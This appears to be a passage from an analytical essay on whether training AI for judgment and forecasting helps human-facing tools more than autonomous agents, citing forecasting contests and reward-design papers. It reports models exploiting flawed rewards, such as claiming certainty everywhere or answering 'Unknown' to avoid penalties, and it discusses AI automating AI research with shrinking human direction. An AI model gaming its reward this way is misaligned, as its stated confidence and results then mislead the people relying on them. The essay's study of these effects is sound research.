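|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Finding information online | 19.7% | 41.2% |
| Asawa and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Tax problems | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Using software tools over several turns | 57.8% | 67.8% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Using software tools over several turns | 54.9% | 63.1% |

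These results show that advice can improve agents, sometimes by a lot, and that even a small adviser can help a much stronger model. They don't show that better judgment helps agents as much as it helps people. Asawa's and Agrawal's teams trained their advisers on another model's success at a task, a signal close to the rewards usually used today. Neither team trained a model to advise people and then measured how much it helped an agent. Asawa and colleagues also used their method to learn individual users' unstated preferences, so it can serve people too.

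### Fewer bad choices in a long task

Better judgment also helps a single model that works alone. Suppose an agent must make *n* choices, each sound with probability *p*, and one bad choice ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per choice, that chance falls to one half after about 34 choices, and at 99%, after about 69. Halving the rate of bad choices roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time.

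Someone who asks the same model a single question would see its reliability rise by only one percentage point. But this comparison overstates how much judgment rewards favor agents, because a person who follows a model's advice through a long project gains from the same arithmetic. The benefit specific to agents is that people can leave them alone for longer. Agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they succeed at real tasks more often than the formula predicts.

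Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation is consistent with this account. It recommends an adviser for long tasks in which most steps are mechanical but an excellent plan is crucial. Anthropic considers an adviser a weaker fit for single questions and answers because there is "nothing to plan".

Agents can now complete longer tasks. Anthropic measures the length of a software task by how long it takes people. By that measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a model released a year later could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. These gains reflect both better judgment and better coding, and the figures don't separate the two.

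The success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks is a little more informative, because the method isn't specified in advance. It reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two or three days.

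In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, the more expertise people brought, the more work Claude did per instruction. This may be because experts attempt different projects, but one would also expect it if good decisions about what to do let an agent go further by itself. A model that could make those decisions might reduce the need for the expert.

### Training research taste

The same reasoning is most worrying when the long task is AI research. People's remaining advantage there is largely what researchers call "taste", the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach.

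Anthropic's experiments show how much of the other work AI models can already do. In one, the company gave agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between a basic result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

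Amdahl's law applies here as well. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction might be a single-digit percentage of research work. If it takes 5% of the time, and AI reduces everything else to almost nothing, research can become at most 20 times faster while people set the direction. To raise that limit, people would have to choose directions faster or AI would have to choose them. The estimate leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, which could impose a lower limit.

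Developers can train at least part of this skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better in experiments. The skill carried over to a separate set of ideas, compiled differently, on which models trained with reinforcement learning did about 3% better than models trained to give the answer directly. However, choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on.

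The training signal in that experiment is unusual for judgment, because a measured result can settle which idea was better. AI research produces many such results, much faster than public policy does. A general effort to reward judgment could therefore improve decisions about AI experiments well before it improves decisions about sanctions or schools. That delay would be a problem for the hopeful case even if good training signals for policy were eventually developed.

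Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research Claude directs. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also can't separate better taste from better execution. Even so, it suggests that the part of research reserved for people was shrinking quickly.

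People disagree about how much taste matters. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its speed depends largely on tools and resources. If so, AI could automate most research without excellent taste, and rewarding taste would add less danger than those worried about it suppose. The danger is greater if progress depends mostly on a few good choices.

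### Wei Dai's question

All of this assumes that better judgment comes from training aimed at judgment. In a 2026 comment to Goldhaber on the essay about wise AI advisers, Wei Dai raised a concern about scarce data that challenges this assumption. Models learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous amounts of data, which philosophy and long-term strategy don't offer.

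Dai asked whether good reasoning in those fields depends on models learning as efficiently as people. A model that could learn philosophy from a few examples could presumably learn almost anything else that way, which would be a large advance in general capability. If better reasoning can't be separated from that advance, Dai wanted to know how people working on better reasoning could avoid succeeding before others, such as those working on AI alignment, were ready.

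Goldhaber agreed that good reasoning would not outpace general capability by default, but he saw three ways it might. Developers could change how efficiently models learn, invest heavily in data and feedback about reasoning on unclear questions, or build systems around existing models that draw out better reasoning. He hoped a competition would produce early examples of such systems, but he had no examples ready of the data and feedback approach.

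Changing how efficiently models learn is what Dai feared. Better data and feedback avoid this if they teach particular skills, though developers would still have to find such data and feedback. Building around an existing model is probably the safest of these answers because it leaves the model's general ability alone. But Anthropic's adviser product is also built around existing models, and its purpose is to improve agents. The reply shows that judgment could conceivably be improved separately from general ability, but not that the improvement would help people more than agents.

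### Why an equal flow could still help

The best answer to the worried view is to accept most of it. Judgment training can help agents as much as it helps tools and still raise the tools' share of the total, as in the hypothetical example of ten training units.

The same point can be put more generally. Let today's training add *A* to agents and *T* to tools, and let judgment training add *a* and *t*. The tools' share rises whenever

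*t* / *a* > *T* / *A*

In the example, today's training favors agents over tools by three to one. Judgment training would worsen the balance only if it favored agents by more than that, so it could help agents twice as much as tools and still improve the balance. As long as today's training favors agents, an equal benefit to agents and tools is not enough to defeat the case for judgment rewards.

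This answer will not satisfy someone who fears what agents can do in absolute terms, because the extra judgment could help agents automate AI research even if the balance improves.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* goes further and questions whether promoting tools is safe at all. It argues that language models used as planners are mostly harmless by themselves but build up a stock of planning ability that agents can use when they arrive. One might then prefer agents to arrive sooner, before the stock grows. This worry was more natural when agents lagged far behind language models. Developers now connect new models to agents almost immediately, which leaves less time for unused ability to accumulate.

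People and agents may also benefit less equally than a shared calculation suggests. Agrawal and colleagues found that an adviser trained with one company's model also helped another company's model, but not as much as an adviser trained for that model. Some of what the first adviser had learned was specific to the model it trained with. People differ from agents much more than two language models do from each other, in what they already know, what they overlook and how much advice they can absorb. Training an adviser on those differences might produce gains that an agent could not fully use.

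## The view that demand and general progress decide, whatever is rewarded

On a third view, what developers reward mostly makes no lasting difference, though both sides so far assume it does. General-purpose models keep improving at nearly everything, so they soon match whatever skill a special reward could teach. Buyers then decide whether that skill goes into a tool or an agent. A laboratory that spent a year rewarding good forecasts would get them a little sooner than it otherwise would have, but it would have no say over whether an analyst or a trading program used them.

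These are separate claims. General models might catch up quickly while rewards still influence who benefits in the meantime. Or they might never quite catch up, and buyers might still use even the specialized models as agents.

### How a head start disappears

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up useful tools, but they say one danger is that other development could swamp the effort. Companies fill many of the best opportunities in a profitable field, so an extra project may add little at first, and later investment or a better underlying model can then make that contribution irrelevant. Automation makes this worse. If AI systems can soon do a year of today's development work for almost nothing, paying people to do it now only makes the tools available a little sooner.

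Displacement happens when a project replaces work that someone would have done anyway. Suppose a foundation pays engineers to build a forecasting assistant, and a company that had planned to build one decides not to. The world gets the same assistant at about the same time, so the foundation's money makes no difference.

A tool can also become obsolete before it does any good. It may stop working with newer AI systems, or those systems may make it unnecessary, as deep learning did with earlier translation software.

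Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that strong and lasting boosts will be rare, but they don't think these dangers rule out useful ones. The market might take a year or two to compensate for an outside project, and an early gain can compound in the meantime. Funders can choose neglected applications, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. They can also attract companies to an application by showing that it is valuable. To keep projects from becoming obsolete, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest aiming for results soon and building high-quality datasets rather than software tied to a particular model.

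That last suggestion is encouraging for training signals, because a large set of past questions with known outcomes can train next year's model as well as this year's. But demand and general progress are most likely to swamp the effect of a reward where companies already want the skill, so a reward for predicting share prices would probably achieve less than one for advice on pandemic policy.

### When tools become cheap to build

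Forethought takes the point about automation further in its April 2026 essay. It argues that two years earlier the main limit on tools for finding out what is true was the quality of the underlying models, but now it is that few people have done the work of building the tools. Once AI systems can do most of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly.

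The difficulties will then lie elsewhere, including in computing power, adoption and trust. Automated research needs computing power to run the AI researchers and their experiments, and perhaps for training. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre early tool could keep its lead over a better one, especially if it recommends itself to its users. Forethought calls this trust lock-in, and its main proposed remedy is open systems that outsiders can audit.

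So far this fits the third view well, because money and trust decide which tools people use. But Forethought expects another bottleneck in ground truth, its term for the reliable feedback that training signals need. People can supply it by judging answers themselves, but that becomes relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose building a tool costs $90,000 and having experts judge its answers costs $10,000. If automation cuts the building cost to $5,000, the experts' share of the total rises from a tenth to two thirds. General progress could therefore make good training signals more valuable.

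### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of the third view, because it has a usable reward in the Brier score and plenty of potential buyers. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for someone with an exceptional record of prediction. A public contest called ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It adjusts each Brier score *B* for the difficulty of the questions and turns it into an index:

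index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. In the autumn, Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Harford points out that a forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

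The contest's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, had reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would 41% of the time produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The p-values for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank ahead of the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

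Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, though discussion and updating are essential to their normal work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute itself acknowledged the 2024 baseline and planned a new human round for the fall. Good Judgment also questioned how much judgment the questions required. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which forecasters could answer largely by looking up statistics.

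A more technical objection is that forecasters can see the prediction platform's current price for each of these questions, and that price is already a decent forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the price when each was tested separately (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). But with 527 tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, and no forecaster's advantage over the price remained significant after a correction for this.

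Dominus still gives some weight to the two separate results, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the contest's fixed benchmark, than for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already scored well. The test was also slightly harder than it sounds, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price forecasters saw. Even so, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who had copied the price they were given.

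General models score much better when they are given the price. The organizers' own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, close to the 70.9 that copying it would have earned. A general model can therefore look almost as good as the crowd because it was given the crowd's answer.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest with current human forecasts. It compares the ten best bots, as a team, with ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 season the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

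100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. The last column below converts each score into an equivalent case in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals' lead significant? | Bots' equivalent probability |
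|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

The summer p-value was 0.935, so equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best professionals may still have an edge, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

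This supports the first half of the third view fairly well. In about a year, bots went from clearly worse than professionals to nearly level with them on short-term questions. It is much less certain whether bots can improve on a good market price.

### How long a specialized system stays ahead

Most AI forecasters are general models inside a program that guides their research. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. Another start-up, Torchcast, also trains its own models. These contests are therefore better evidence about the software around a model than about training rewards. AI forecasters can evidently get close to the top human level without every developer training a model for the task, but a reward designed for forecasting might still have got them there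 sooner.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has given two estimates of how long such software keeps its advantage. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put general models 9 to 12 months behind the best specialized systems. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the gap at about six months and expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Metaculus had earlier estimated that good software was equivalent to about nine months of progress in the models, although several people in the field told Alexander that this was too low.

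The length of a lead depends on how fast everything else improves:

lead in months = advantage in points / general models' gain in points per month

In July, bots were gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, so a nine-month lead equaled about 8 points. If general progress were twice as fast, an 8-point lead would last only four and a half months.

This assumes that the advantage stays with the old model. If developers can move their software to each new model, they keep the 8 points each time. Metaculus's own simple bots, which give a general model some news and a prompt of about 30 lines, partly test this. The best of them came 2nd out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Elaborate software had become more useful as models improved, which is the opposite of what swamping predicts. But part of the drop may be due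 to an older model, because the best simple bot used GPT-5.1 while most of the leading competitors who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

A developer can keep renewing its lead in forecasting and still see its methods spread to others. Hobbyists made seven of the spring's top ten bots, and Alexander expects the large AI companies to copy what the forecasting start-ups have done. This would please a funder who wants everyone to have better forecasts, but not one who hoped to give careful decision-makers an advantage over reckless ones.

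### Who uses the forecasts

Trading was an early use, and the most impressive stories come from people who sell forecasting systems. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims. The first founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had arrived. PPC Land, reporting on Anthropic's usage data for early 2026, also lists automated trading and market operations among the growing uses of Claude by other companies' software. Some of these uses, such as proposing investments and informing traders of market conditions, are closer to advice than to action.

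Individuals can buy forecasts too. Alexander paid the start-up FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Five minutes later it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A competitor, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, so few people would have asked them about colds. General progress and low prices have helped people get such forecasts, whether or not anyone designed a reward for that purpose.

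Forecasting organizations use AI themselves. Good Judgment uses it for tasks ranging from writing questions to drafting reports, and always keeps people involved in client work. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from three AI companies, with their reasoning, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Neither example shows that using AI improved anyone's decisions.

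Public evidence of government use is thin, and in July Alexander treated such use mainly as something to hope for. The clearest case, the sale of the company Rhombus's tools to the US military, is discouraging. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, from the news division of the American watchdog group POGO, reports that retired generals and defense officials helped sell the tools, and that the company's pitch didn't always match reality. *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (Federal News Network, 2026) discusses the same case. Officials were evidently interested in predictive AI, but personal connections helped sell it, and a public record of accuracy like those in the forecasting contests would have been a better guide.

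Even a forecaster with a good record may not persuade people when it matters. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him. He may be right about their limits, but a minister could use the same reasoning to dismiss an unwelcome forecast about a favorite policy.

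de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests a more practical obstacle. A single probability gives decision-makers little help, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks that AI's ability to answer detailed follow-up questions could finally make forecasts useful to everyone. If so, the order in which agents and people benefit may depend partly on the product. A trading program can use a bare number at once, whereas most people need an explanation.

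### Delegating and collaborating

Forecasting is a small part of what people do with AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports, covers use of Claude more broadly. It separates automation, where people delegate a task, from augmentation, where they learn something, get feedback or work through a task with Claude.

The balance between augmentation and automation in Claude's chat application has shifted in both directions. In the September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which people delegated a whole task had risen from 27% to 39%, and automation had overtaken augmentation. By November, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation. The company mentions product changes in that period, such as the ability to create files. In February 2026, augmentation stood at 53%, according to PPC Land.

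By contrast, automation was still dominant where other companies connected their own software to Claude, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. PPC Land reports a sharp fall in the next set of data but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall may not reflect a change in behavior.

The June report contains the best evidence that products influence how people use a skill. Anthropic (2026) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points more than Claude's chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. For example, to produce a blog post, people typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in chat but gave Claude Code a single instruction.

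The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared sessions that used Sonnet models in both products. Anthropic concludes that the product likely matters more than the model. The comparison doesn't prove that the product causes people to delegate, because people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code. But either way, something other than the training reward accounts for much of the difference, as the third view would predict.

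These figures don't measure whether anyone made better decisions. A person who spends an hour revising an advertisement with Claude counts as augmented. Guidance is closer to judgment support, but it was the main output of only 11% of conversations, and over 80% of those were personal. The data also come from one company's users, and counting conversations gives a quick question the same weight as a long project.

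Counting hours instead of conversations can give a very different picture. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Managers were also putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment when hiring. Agents at Anthropic are therefore doing a growing amount of the work while human judgment is becoming more sought after, and a single percentage for augmentation can't measure both trends.

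Other employers are also still working out how to divide the work. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. By their account, companies often got the most out of AI when they redesigned jobs and teams to suit it. Companies would still have to make those decisions if models were trained differently.

### Where a reward could still matter

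Buyers also influence which rewards developers build, as the laboratories' move into office work showed, so demand and rewards are not really rival explanations. If companies will pay for a skill, they will probably also pay for a way to train it, and an outside funder can add little. The funder can add more by supporting skills that people need but few customers will pay to improve.

General progress has not closed all of these gaps, even in forecasting. Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (one of seven famous problems in mathematics), and AI has since solved one. About a year earlier, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute also found a weakness in forecasts that depend on a choice, such as what would happen if a government adopted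 a certain policy.

Some of the missing training data will take time to collect, however cheap software becomes. Forethought suggests gathering people's judgments of what wise decisions look like and recording researchers' internal discussions as they happen. More AI labor may not speed this up much, so a better model later couldn't easily make up for a late start. Forethought also recommends training models only on text from before a strict cutoff date, so researchers can test forecasting methods on events the models don't know about.

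## Whether training a model to forecast also makes it a better agent

Developers can already use real outcomes to reward forecasting, unlike other parts of judgment, so it is a good way to test whether a better judge is also a better agent. An ideal test would train a model only on forecasts and then compare it with the original model at agent work, such as repairing software or booking travel. The studies of trained forecasters discussed here measured only forecasts and, in some cases, how the model searched for evidence. Other researchers have let models bet on their own forecasts, and their results show how much can go wrong between making a prediction and acting on it.

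### Turning old news into training questions

Training would be too slow if every reward took three months to arrive. Developers therefore ask the model about events that have already happened but are so recent that its training data contains little about them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* to train OpenForecaster, a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model.

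The researchers began with 248,321 articles from five news outlets and had a language model write three questions about each. Most of the questions ask for a name or a place, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Prediction markets have many yes-or-no questions, but a model can get half of those right by luck, so training on them reinforces bad reasoning along with good.

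A second language model checked the questions, and fewer than one in ten survived:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the articles | 744,963 |
| About the future, with one clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

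More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. The checking model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a simple search for the answer's exact wording caught the rest. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to spot the answer instead of predicting it. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaked answers.

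The whole training set cost about $2,200 to produce, just above the usual price range that Barber and Denain reported for a single training task. So cost is not what keeps laboratories from rewarding forecasts.

### Why the reward has two parts

OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Another model compares the answer with what happened, and the reward is

- 1 + [1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is right
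- 0 − *q*² if it is wrong

The 1 or 0 at the front rewards accuracy. The rest is a Brier score, modified so that higher is better and a forecast with no confidence scores zero.

Rewarding accuracy alone fails because the model's stated confidence, *q*, then has no effect on the reward, so the model can claim to be certain of everything without penalty. In a trial with this reward, the average Brier-type score fell below zero, so the model would have scored better by stating zero confidence in every answer.

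The Brier part alone fails for a less obvious reason. Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, and the model honestly reports 5%. It can expect

0.05 × 0.0975 − 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0025

A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence gets a reward of zero. A plausible guess on a hard question has an expected reward of only 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing by thinking of one. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the accuracy part raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525, 21 times as much. When Chandak and colleagues used both parts, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

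One might worry that paying extra for right answers would bring back the overconfidence. It doesn't, because for an answer with a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p* + *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the Brier score's usual penalty for misreporting, so the model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. The other terms grow with *p*, so it also scores higher by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

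Even with a good reward, the training algorithm can cause problems. Chandak and colleagues trained with DeepSeek's formula but left out the division by the group's standard deviation to keep training stable. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can also distort the probabilities.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's 16 or so attempts all fall close to 80%. Their Brier scores are about four times as spread out if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by this spread therefore gives extra weight to the likely outcome, and by Ye and colleagues' formula, it trains the model toward about 94% instead of 80%. In their experiments, models trained with the division became steadily more overconfident while their accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

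### Better calibration is not agency

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025. The questions were based on articles from news outlets that weren't used for training. For each question, the models could read five news excerpts, all published at least a month before the event. OpenForecaster got a better Brier-type score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 but somewhat less accurate than other large models.

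A smaller trial with 20,000 questions shows more clearly what the training changed. Accuracy on open-ended questions rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%, but the Brier-type score rose from −0.009 to 0.086, because the model's confidence became a much better guide to which of its answers were right. Training on the full set raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points. However, that model had not been through this kind of reinforcement learning before, so part of its gain may have come from learning to reason rather than to forecast.

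Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster's improvement in calibration carried over to three standard tests, which it took without any news: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects). This is good evidence that rewarding a model for its forecasts can teach it something general about its own uncertainty.

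Other skills carried over less well. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved open-ended forecasts, and training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts, so Chandak and colleagues had to mix the two. On a test of whether long-term predictions are logically consistent, contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another in the paper's detailed results, though its main text gives 44% and 19%. But the probabilities the model gave to an event and its opposite became less consistent. If forecasting skill doesn't transfer reliably from one kind of question to another, there is little reason to assume that it transfers to an agent's tasks, such as booking a flight.

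A model can also be well calibrated without being a good agent. One that answers 30% of questions correctly and always states 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it may be unable to plan, use software or recover from a mistake. Chandak and colleagues didn't test OpenForecaster on any agent tasks, so their results can't show whether it became a better agent.

Calibration could still help an agent that already has those abilities. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%. An agent could follow a similar rule and ask its user before deleting a file if it is only 60% sure that it has the right one. It would be a better agent because it would make fewer mistakes, but it would also leave more decisions to a person. This is one of the few improvements to agents that most people on both sides of the dispute would probably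 welcome.

### Forecasters that do their own research

A forecasting reward affects agents more directly if the forecaster is already an agent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system that can only state a probability is at the low end. A system is more of an agent if it has more actions to choose from and if each choice depends more on what it has just found. OpenForecaster is near the low end, because a separate program picked its news excerpts.

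Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's recipe to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and let the trained model do its own research in the tests. This is about as close as anyone has come to the ideal experiment, although the task was still forecasting. Learning to judge ready-made evidence apparently made the model do less research. It searched, read or ran code 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 times for the original model. Its forecasts improved on one test and got worse on another, but the margins of error overlapped both times.

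Newer projects make research part of the training. In most of them, the model can search dated news, open articles and sometimes run code before it gives a probability. The forecast's Brier score then serves as the reward for every step that led to it, including the choice of what to search for.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a forecasting environment from 1,568 past events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. A model can return to the same event on several dates, each time seeing only the news up to that date. All 12 models they tested made better forecasts when they could do research. GPT-5.5's Brier score, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564. These scores add up the errors over every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Because research helps this much, rewarding a model for good forecasts also strongly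 rewards better research.

They also trained a small model to imitate a larger one's research. Its tool calls per forecast rose from 1.4 to 3.7, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771, so the small model was worse than an uninformed forecast before training and only slightly better afterward.

AlphaBet, a training method that uses the same environment, replaces imitation with a reward. GLM-4.5-Air researched 1,028 events on several dates each and received a score for every forecast once the outcome was known. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then had both versions of the model make forecasts from both sets of articles, without searching any further:

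| Who reads the articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Finding better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and turning the same articles into better probabilities improved it by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total gain. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made slightly better forecasts from the second set of articles, so the trained model had not just learned to find articles that suited its own way of forecasting. Training on this reward therefore improved the model's ability to find evidence, which is an agent's skill, but it improved the model's judgment much more.

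The reward was less successful with memory, which matters a great deal for an agent on a long task. Some versions of AlphaBet kept a notebook of evidence and open questions from one date to the next, and they did slightly worse than versions that started fresh each time (0.630 against 0.626). Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the reward treats each forecast separately, so writing a note that helps a later forecast is not rewarded. Forecast-Dojo also found mixed results from notebooks, in models without this training. A notebook cut the cost of research for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24%, but improved the forecasts of only 6 of the 12 models. A reward that gave notes credit for later forecasts might do better, and would be closer to how developers might train an agent for long projects.

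*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. Every evening, small models answer 500 questions about the next day and must search the web at least once for each. The following evening, a program looks up the outcomes and updates the models. In a five-day check, the program could not find an outcome for about 36% of the questions and discarded them. After eight days, all three models had become more accurate and better calibrated. But Han and colleagues did not block access to prediction markets, so the models may have partly learned to look up the crowd's forecast, which is a useful research skill but not better judgment.

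### Knowing when to stop searching

More research is not always better. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,100 Polymarket questions with the market price hidden. The model could search up to three times and had to submit a probability within ten turns. If it submitted nothing, it scored 0.55 out of 1, less than it would for always submitting a probability of 50%.

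Training reduced the model's attempts to search from 3.8 per question to 2.25. It had been trying to search more often than the rules allowed, and it learned to stop when further searches were turning up nothing. It also learned to submit a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time, and its calibration error fell by 31%. Finishing tasks and staying within limits are useful to any agent, so the habits this model learned from a forecasting reward could plausibly help with other work.

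The forecasts were not very good. Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other well-known models, at about 5% of Opus's cost. But on this version of the Brier score, where lower is better, always answering 50% earns 0.25. None of the models did better than that, while the market price scored 0.189. The training evidently taught the model to avoid large mistakes, but it is much less clear that it taught the model to predict outcomes.

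One of the published examples also shows that an outcome reward can give a high score to a poorly researched forecast. The trained model was asked, as of June 2026, how likely Donald Trump was to have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It searched for news from the 2024 campaign and reasoned as if that election had not yet happened. A filter blocked the pages it tried to open. It answered 20%, and because no meeting took place, it earned an excellent score. Over thousands of questions, good research should score better than luck like this, but any single reward may reinforce a poor method.

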